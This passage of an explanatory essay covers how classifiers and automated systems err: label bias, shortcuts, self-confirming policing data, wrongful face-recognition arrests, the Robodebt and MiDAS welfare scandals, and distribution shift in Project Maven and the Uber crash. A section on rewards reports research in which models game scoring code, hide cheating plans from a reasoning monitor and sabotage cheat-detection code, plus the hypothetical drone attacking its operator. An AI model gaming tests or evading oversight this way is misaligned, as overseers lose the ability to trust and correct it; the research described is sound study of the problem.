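which is lowest when s = r. With enough data, then, the model tends to score a group by the share of it that analysts labelled "combatant". If the 200 mistakes are scattered at random among the 9,200 civilians, a typical civilian scores about 0.02. This is far below any sensible threshold, and the mistakes do almost no harm.

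But analysts do not make mistakes at random. Suppose 250 of the civilians often travelled to tribal meetings, in a pattern no combatant shared, and the analysts mislabelled 200 of these men as combatants. The model will score everyone in this group at about 0.8. With a threshold of 0.70, it flags all 250, including the 50 whom the analysts labelled correctly.

The share of errors grows when the program is applied to a large population in which few men are combatants. Among a million men, of whom 1,000 are combatants, about 27,000 civilians would fit the meeting pattern if the pattern is as common as it was in the records. Even if the program catches every combatant and makes no other mistakes, about 96% of the men it flags would be civilians, although only a fifth of the positive labels were wrong.

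More data of the same kind would not help. Ten times as many records would include 2,500 men who travelled to meetings, with 2,000 of them labelled "combatant", and the score would still be 0.8. A larger sample only makes the model more exact about what the analysts believed. Correcting it takes fresh labels from better evidence, such as what the men turned out to have done, and somebody has to go and collect that. (Labels can also be accurate records of the wrong thing, as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to stand for need, which is a separate fault.)

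### Features that merely accompany the class

A model can also learn to make errors from data that is labeled correctly. Training reinforces the use of any feature that helps separate the classes, even if it is unrelated to what the designers care about. Researchers call these unrelated features shortcuts.

Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai, in New York, showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Knowing where an image came from was therefore enough to make a good guess at the diagnosis without looking at the lungs. The researchers also trained a model to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images. Scanners differ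 between hospitals, as do details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

The pneumonia model gave a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without it 93% of the time on new images from the same two hospital systems, but only 82% of the time on images from a third. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other system would have achieved 86% on the combined data from those two systems. The model may still have used the lungs, since it did much better than chance at the third hospital, where this shortcut would not work. But the results show that testing on held-out images, the usual safeguard, can overstate a model's performance, because those images contain the same shortcut.

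A neural network can learn an incidental feature of its training data instead of the thing it is meant to recognise. People often illustrate this with an unverified story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it worked well until somebody noticed that the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found no original report of the experiment, and the versions disagree on the details.

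Extra X-rays from the same two hospital systems would not have removed the shortcut. Images from many hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia would have weakened it, because knowing which scanner was used would then do little to help predict pneumonia. More data can therefore correct this error if they remove the correlation between the feature and the class, but developers first have to suspect that the correlation exists. The NSA would likewise have needed examples of both couriers and reporters to tell them apart.

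### Errors that confirm themselves

Developers could find all these faults if they could compare each of a system's outputs with what really happened, but they often learn this only for the people the system acted on.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 adults, 5% of whom carry an illegal weapon. For historical reasons, the police search 800 people in the north and 200 in the south. They find 40 weapons in the north and 10 in the south. If developers label those 50 people "armed" and everyone else "harmless", a model will learn that northerners are four times as likely to be armed. The police then make four fifths of next year's searches in the north and find four times as many weapons there, which seems to confirm the model even though people in both districts carry weapons at the same rate.

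Dividing the number of weapons found by the number of searches would expose the mistake, because the rate is 5% in both places. This works only while the police keep searching some people whom the model rates as safe. If they stop searching in the south, they will never learn that they are missing people with weapons there. Random searches would supply the missing outcomes, but they require searching people without any suspicion, which many societies reasonably refuse to allow.

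The drone campaigns are a more extreme example. If officials count a dead man as a combatant unless intelligence proves otherwise, they record a mistaken strike as a success. Correcting the record would require someone to investigate the death, and people have little reason to investigate an apparent success. A model trained on these records would appear to be excellent at finding combatants.

Face recognition can produce false confirmation within a single case. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store's car park and then discovered it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that investigators ran footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards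 showed he was at work during the sale. The investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. North Carolina police arrested Richardson and held him for 33 days, and Jacksonville then held him for another 53. Prosecutors dropped the charges and released him in May 2026. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

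Like the missile battery's score, an "85% match" need not mean an 85% chance of being right. That chance also depends on how many people the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. A larger database is more likely to include someone who closely resembles a culprit who isn't in it.

The line-up was hardly an independent second test. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, explains why in a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Dillon, whom a Jacksonville investigator's search had also wrongly flagged. The software picks an innocent person because he resembles the culprit. The police then place his picture among those of people who resemble him, rather than the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face will naturally pick the man the software chose, and so appear to confirm the software's error.

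The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said of Dillon's case that he would throw out any officer who brought him a face match as the only grounds for arrest. But Reason found no investigative step in Richardson's case besides the face match and the line-up. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, concludes that the police treated possible matches as grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads.

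By June 2026, according to Reason, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 because of false face matches. The true number is probably higher, because a person is counted only if they find out that police used face recognition, prove their innocence and come to the attention of a lawyer or reporter. Richardson had time cards as proof. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom police accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, spent months in jail until her lawyer obtained bank records that placed her at home. An innocent suspect without such records might accept a plea bargain, and the police would then count the match as correct. The ACLU's figure also can't be used to calculate an error rate without the number of arrests that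 followed correct matches.

British records are no better. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but with records this poor, that is weak evidence that there were none. A year later, police inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The inspectors also found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police wrongly arrested one man, Alvi Choudhury, and held him for nine hours.

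British police photograph the people they detain, and the inspectors found that some photographs the police should have deleted under their own rules could still be searched. If a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, the innocent person's photograph may therefore stay in the database, where later searches could match it again.

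## Wrong proxies, penalties and rewards

Designers who use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need have chosen the wrong thing for their model to predict. The model can predict future bills very well, and checking the billing records for mistakes won't reveal the problem.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

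The product was a learned model that used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. Its developers had left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their costs and health in the following year. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

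The two findings fit together because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors, but their data can't separate these. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of treatment. One gets all of it, but the other gets only $8,000 of it because she can't take time off work. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank her as healthier. Her undertreatment therefore leads to a false negative, and she misses out on help.

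Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the hospital put forward automatically. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, which is the figure people usually quote, although no working model produced it. The researchers also trained new models and tested them on patients held out of training. The Black share of the top 3% was 14.1% with total cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label therefore nearly doubled the share, a large increase but considerably smaller than the one in the simulation.

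The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model ranked highest. A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients therefore has some reason to keep the cost label, and the researchers accept that cost is a reasonable target for a program meant partly to save money. But cost is a bad target when the hospital treats the score as a measure of need.

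Developers can catch this kind of fault before using a model if they have some data on the outcome they care about. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method for comparing candidate labels could identify the less biased one from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

Giving a model more information may make its predictions worse when nobody can observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider models that predict future arrests as a proxy for future crimes. If two men have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, he has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. But he is also more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. A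 model that uses his neighbourhood will therefore raise his risk score, which improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crimes.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose designers are considering adding an input to a model. If, among people who are alike on the existing inputs, the new one rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome (or the reverse), then leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome, at least when the new input enters the model linearly. Designers can check in their data how the input relates to the proxy, but they usually have to guess how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues themselves had to simulate the crimes in their criminal-justice example.

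### When someone else pays for a false alarm

A system can also have the right target but the wrong penalties for errors. The rule for setting a threshold by the harm each kind of error does gives a sensible answer only if whoever applies it counts the full harm of both kinds.

Suppose a welfare agency loses $2,000 whenever it misses a fraudulent claimant, and a false accusation costs an innocent claimant $8,000 in legal fees, lost work and distress. Counting both losses, the agency should accuse someone only if the probability of fraud exceeds 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%. But the agency itself might pay only $20 in postage and staff time for a false accusation, and if it uses that figure instead, the threshold drops to 20 / (20 + 2,000), or about 1%.

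If the agency accuses 1,000 claimants who each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent, it recovers $100,000 from 50 fraudsters and spends $19,000 on the other 950 people. This counts as a success on the agency's books, but those 950 people lose $7.6 million between them.

The problem gets worse if some innocent people pay. If the falsely accused pay $500 on average, a false accusation earns the agency an average of $480 net. The cost of a false positive is then −$480, which puts the threshold for accusing someone below zero, so the agency profits from accusing everybody, however unlikely the fraud.

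An agency's decisions can fit this calculation even if nobody performs it. If the agency treats a discrepancy in the records as fraud unless the claimant proves otherwise, the effect is much the same as setting a threshold near zero.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced such a system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. It used fixed rules to compare claimants' records with what employers had reported. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant had stopped checking. It could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. State law at the time set the penalty at four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

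MiDAS ran without human backup until August 2015 and decided cases going back to 2007. It falsely accused about 20,000 people, a figure Government Technology attributes to the agency. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in all, and that the state found 93% of those it re-examined were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 further findings. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported reversing 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. If that share held for all 28,000, roughly 13,000 more findings were wrong.

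Appeals and audits exposed the error. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so that figure alone would exaggerate the error rate, but the state's later review found almost the same rate. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so many could not appeal in time. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

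### Australia: an average year

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. It also applied a simple, fixed rule. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for the whole year. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

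Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She declares all her income correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules), she appears to owe A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty raises the debt to A$6,435. Averaging is accurate for people whose pay never varies, but people on benefits are especially likely to have had irregular work.

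The recipient could correct the figures online if she received the letter and still had payslips from up to five years earlier. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, describes pilots in which only about 40% of recipients made contact. So the department had evidence before the full launch that most people would not respond and that the averaged figure would decide their cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The designers had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

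By then newspapers had reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and welfare groups had explained the flaw to the minister. The scheme still survived an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that its rules reflected the law. One reason was that Serena Wilson, an official involved in the scheme, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found. Individual members of the appeals tribunal set debts aside because averaging did not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest.

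Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt, and in November the court declared the same. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, puts the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000. The Royal Commission that followed called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second class-action settlement, which requires the government to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, for a package of measures that ministers had expected to save A$1.7 billion.

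### The Netherlands: a learned model and a merciless rule

The Dutch childcare-benefits affair is harder to classify. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials then checked high-scoring applications by hand. People often describe the affair as an algorithm that accused parents of fraud, which leaves out the officials' part. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged an applicant, and that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

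The model selected parents for checks, but a fixed repayment rule ruined families. If parents had failed to pay part of their own share of the childcare fees, or couldn't document it, the authority demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also investigated childcare agencies it suspected of organised fraud and treated the parents who used them as suspects. It labelled many parents as cases of "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. The model had flagged some of these parents, while others were caught up in investigations that people had started. Public accounts don't establish the proportions.

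Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and more have since qualified for compensation. The lawyer Eva González Pérez brought early cases, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament uncovered the rest. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. The Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned a month later.

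### Would it have happened without computers?

There is a lot of evidence that these were failures of policy, and that blaming the software lets the responsible people off. Australian officials ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015 that raised debts from the same unconfirmed figures. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission referred neither him nor Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. In the Netherlands, judges upheld the merciless rule, and in Michigan, nearly half of the reviewed findings that people had helped make were also wrong.

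Robodebt could hardly have reached the scale it did without automation. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year. They chose those most likely to involve a real overpayment and contacted the recipient and, where necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace.

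The old pace also protected people, though nobody designed it to. When an officer has to spend, say, $500 worth of time on each false alarm, the agency loses money by being wrong. In the invented example above, that cost alone would put its threshold at 500 / 2,500, or 20%. If automation cuts the cost to $20, the threshold falls to 1%, even though nobody has decided that innocent claimants matter less.

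In Michigan, the error rate was 93% where the software acted alone and 47.5% among the reviewed cases with some human involvement. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap, but I expect it explains some of it.

The policies explain why the accusations were wrong, and automation explains much of why there were so many.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they required a change in the law. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt's flaw quickly, since anyone who has had a temporary job could see that averaging a year's income can misstate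 what a person earned in a given fortnight.

The policy objection is weaker for the hospital software. No official had decided to give Black patients less help, and the cost label was standard across the industry. With a different technical choice, the software would have selected a noticeably different group from the same patients under the same policy.

### Rewards that an agent learns to raise

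In reinforcement learning, a score takes the place of labels. A program called an agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and acts again. Training adjusts the agent to make its expected total reward as large as possible. The total is usually

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designers leave out of r has no influence on training.

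Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task. In OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Clark and Amodei (2016) trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

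The error here was in the scoring, which in effect classed a burning boat going round in circles as "doing well"; the agent itself didn't misclassify anything. Such an error is more dangerous in a reward than in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the agent towards whatever is wrongly rewarded. Suppose a program that grades code passes one wrong solution in 1,000. Someone who submits a few honest attempts will rarely benefit from this error. But if an agent produces a million wrong solutions during training, about 1,000 of them will pass, and training will make the agent more likely to produce others like them.

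By 2025 this was happening with general-purpose language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks and in under 1% on another set. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which is probably one reason for the difference. Asked in one task to make a program faster, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned that, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain the cheating.

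Punishing the visible signs of cheating can introduce another bad proxy. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a second model to read an agent's written reasoning, which often included explicit plans to get round the tests. When they penalized such statements during training, the agent learned to write down its plans less often, but much of the cheating continued.

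In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other misbehavior. Because the researchers gave the model the tricks, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

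### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent's skills carry over to new situations, but the goal it learned fits only its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, as the designers intended, but in every training level the coin was at the far right-hand end.

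The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so training on those rewards could produce either goal. The pneumonia model that could distinguish between hospitals had the same problem, but an agent with the wrong goal still pursues it skilfully. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

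That remedy requires designers to anticipate the ambiguity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a more general remedy that favours training levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable. This gives more weight to rare levels that separate the two goals. In simple grid worlds, the method worked better than choosing levels at random, but it did not always succeed.

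### The drone that killed nobody

The best-known story about a badly designed reward describes a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing at the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world reported this as a real Air Force test.

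Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military that the Air Force had never run, even in simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, though people still cite it as if it were.

An agent attacking its own operator is a coherent hypothetical case of reward hacking. If the agent earns points only for destroying missile sites, it misses out on points when the operator refuses a strike, and would gain them by removing the operator. For a real agent to learn this, its simulator would have to allow attacks on the operator, and the agent would have to try one during training and score higher afterwards. Designers could avoid this particular outcome by also giving points for obeying a refusal. A reward that depends on whether each target was legitimate is harder to write, because somebody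 has to establish that after every strike. Counting the targets struck is easy, and commanders can fall back on the same count when they judge their own staff.

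## When conditions differ from training

A classifier with correct labels and a sensible objective may still fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The pneumonia model lost accuracy at a third hospital. On a road or a battlefield, conditions can change within an hour, and the operator often gets no sign that the error rates measured in testing no longer apply.

### Three kinds of shift

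Let x stand for an input, such as an image or a radar track, and y for its true class. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting each combination of input and class. It can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that input x belongs to class y, and p(x|y) is the probability that a member of class y produces x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

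In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, developers might train a vision model on daytime images and then use it at night. The correct label for each image is unchanged, since a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, but the model now receives many images of a kind it had little chance to learn from. Blurred cameras, unexpectedly thick fog, and shipping a car designed for American roads to Britain have the same effect.

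In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a ceasefire cuts the share of threats among the aircraft near the missile battery from 2% to 0.2%. Hostile and harmless aircraft look on radar as they did before, so the battery's error rates stay the same, but its precision falls from 27% to about 3.5%.

Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for this by multiplying each aircraft's odds of being a threat by about 0.098. That number is the odds under the new base rate (0.002/0.998) divided by the odds under the old one (0.02/0.98). If an aircraft with a score of 0.74 really had a 74% chance of being a threat before the ceasefire, its odds were 2.85 then and are 0.28 now, which is a probability of about 22%.

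In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), changes. Suppose a militia abandons its white pickup trucks and an aid agency buys them. Aerial pictures of the trucks look the same as last month's, but the people inside are now aid workers, and nobody could discover this from the pictures alone.

Real changes usually combine the three kinds of shift. An army that takes its software from Afghanistan to Ukraine encounters snow, far more tanks, and civilian cars that soldiers have commandeered. Shift also causes errors in systems that use written rules, such as the Patriot battery in 2003 whose criteria for a missile were broad enough to fit a British jet.

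### Why the score can be high and wrong

A classifier often gives an unfamiliar input an extreme score rather than a middling one, and a toy example shows why.

Suppose a model has learned to tell missile launchers from lorries by length alone, with the boundary at 10 metres. It computes z = length − 10 and turns z into a score with the standard formula

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model gives a 12-metre vehicle a score of 0.88 for "launcher". It gives a 40-metre railway carriage a score within a trillionth of 1, though no training example was anywhere near that long. The score depends on how far the input lies on the launcher side of the boundary. The formula doesn't account for whether any training examples lay that far out, and the model has no class for "neither".

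Image classifiers use thousands of features instead of one, but the last step is much the same. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common family of neural networks answers with almost total confidence for nearly all inputs far enough from the training data. Training doesn't discourage this, because it penalizes the model only for its answers on examples in the training set.

An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles performed poorly when it was given data from a different sensor. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the test in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was first given data from a sensor that viewed one missile at a slant, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set of data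 it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The 90% in this example was the model's own score, which nobody had checked against outcomes in the new conditions, and the 25% is a general's rough recollection of one experiment, with no sample size given. It is therefore misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that a system with a claimed accuracy of 90% achieved only 25% in the field. The example is useful for showing how this kind of failure happens, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often.

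The false confidence does more damage than the low accuracy. Suppose a strike is justified only when a target is at least 80% likely to be real, and a program is right about a quarter of the targets it identifies. If it reports 25% confidence, the commander doesn't strike, but if it reports 90%, the commander strikes every target and on average hits the wrong thing three times out of four.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

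Project Maven provides the best public figures on how a military system in regular use performs when conditions differ from its training. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It now also covers satellite images and feeds the Maven Smart System, the software platform American commanders use to plan strikes, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

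Military Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports a similar drop without bad weather. Models that had succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is an almost pure case of covariate shift, because the background changed but what counts as a person did not. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

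None of these figures is defined. A "60%" might be the share of real objects that Maven found, or its precision, which is the share of its detections that were correct. Maven could do well on the first measure and very badly on the second. According to the same review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after it arrived in Ukraine. If a square kilometre held one real military vehicle on average, and Maven found 60% of them, about 6% of its detections would be correct, and someone would have to weed out the rest.

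Maven's models performed worse early on. In Somalia in 2017, they labelled clouds as flying school buses. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after a contractor had made the software useful enough for special forces to want it.

Retraining helped a good deal in Ukraine. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how, in the first weeks of the invasion, American officers gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there, and training one could take 10,000 labelled images. So the Pentagon can adapt its models to new conditions within days if it has plenty of labelled images. It had them for a column of tanks on an open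 road, but collecting 10,000 of a new Chinese missile would be harder.

Two newer claims are more positive, but neither gives a recognition rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has built Maven's image models, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its work has helped raise accuracy to human level or beyond, and CSIS writes that the wider platform has improved dramatically since 2024. The models have probably improved since then, as image recognition in general has, but a claim of human-level accuracy means little without the location and weather in which it was measured. Progress has also been uneven. Manson said in March 2026 that target recognition aboard the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing had not been successful, even though Maven's models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

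A program that misses four objects in ten may recognize fewer than a person does and still catch some that a tired analyst overlooks. On one occasion, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a civilian, a shepherd, walking into the picture. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected the man in under a second.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

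| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
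| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors therefore detected her in good time, and the software tracked something at her position until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The changing classes caused harm because the software was programmed to discard an object's past positions whenever its class changed. It predicted where an object would go by combining those positions with the usual goal of the object's class. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along the lane. Herzberg had been walking steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The class "other" had no goal, and the software treated objects in that class as standing still.

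Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crossing, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had continuously detected her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

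At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds it was too late to do so, and the software registered an emergency but took no action for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The delay was meant to allow time for checking the hazard or for the operator to step in, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. When the delay ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

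By a rough calculation from the speeds in the investigators' table, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph within the software's braking limits. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classed her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped in time if the software had recorded her past positions and projected her path from them, even without classifying her correctly.

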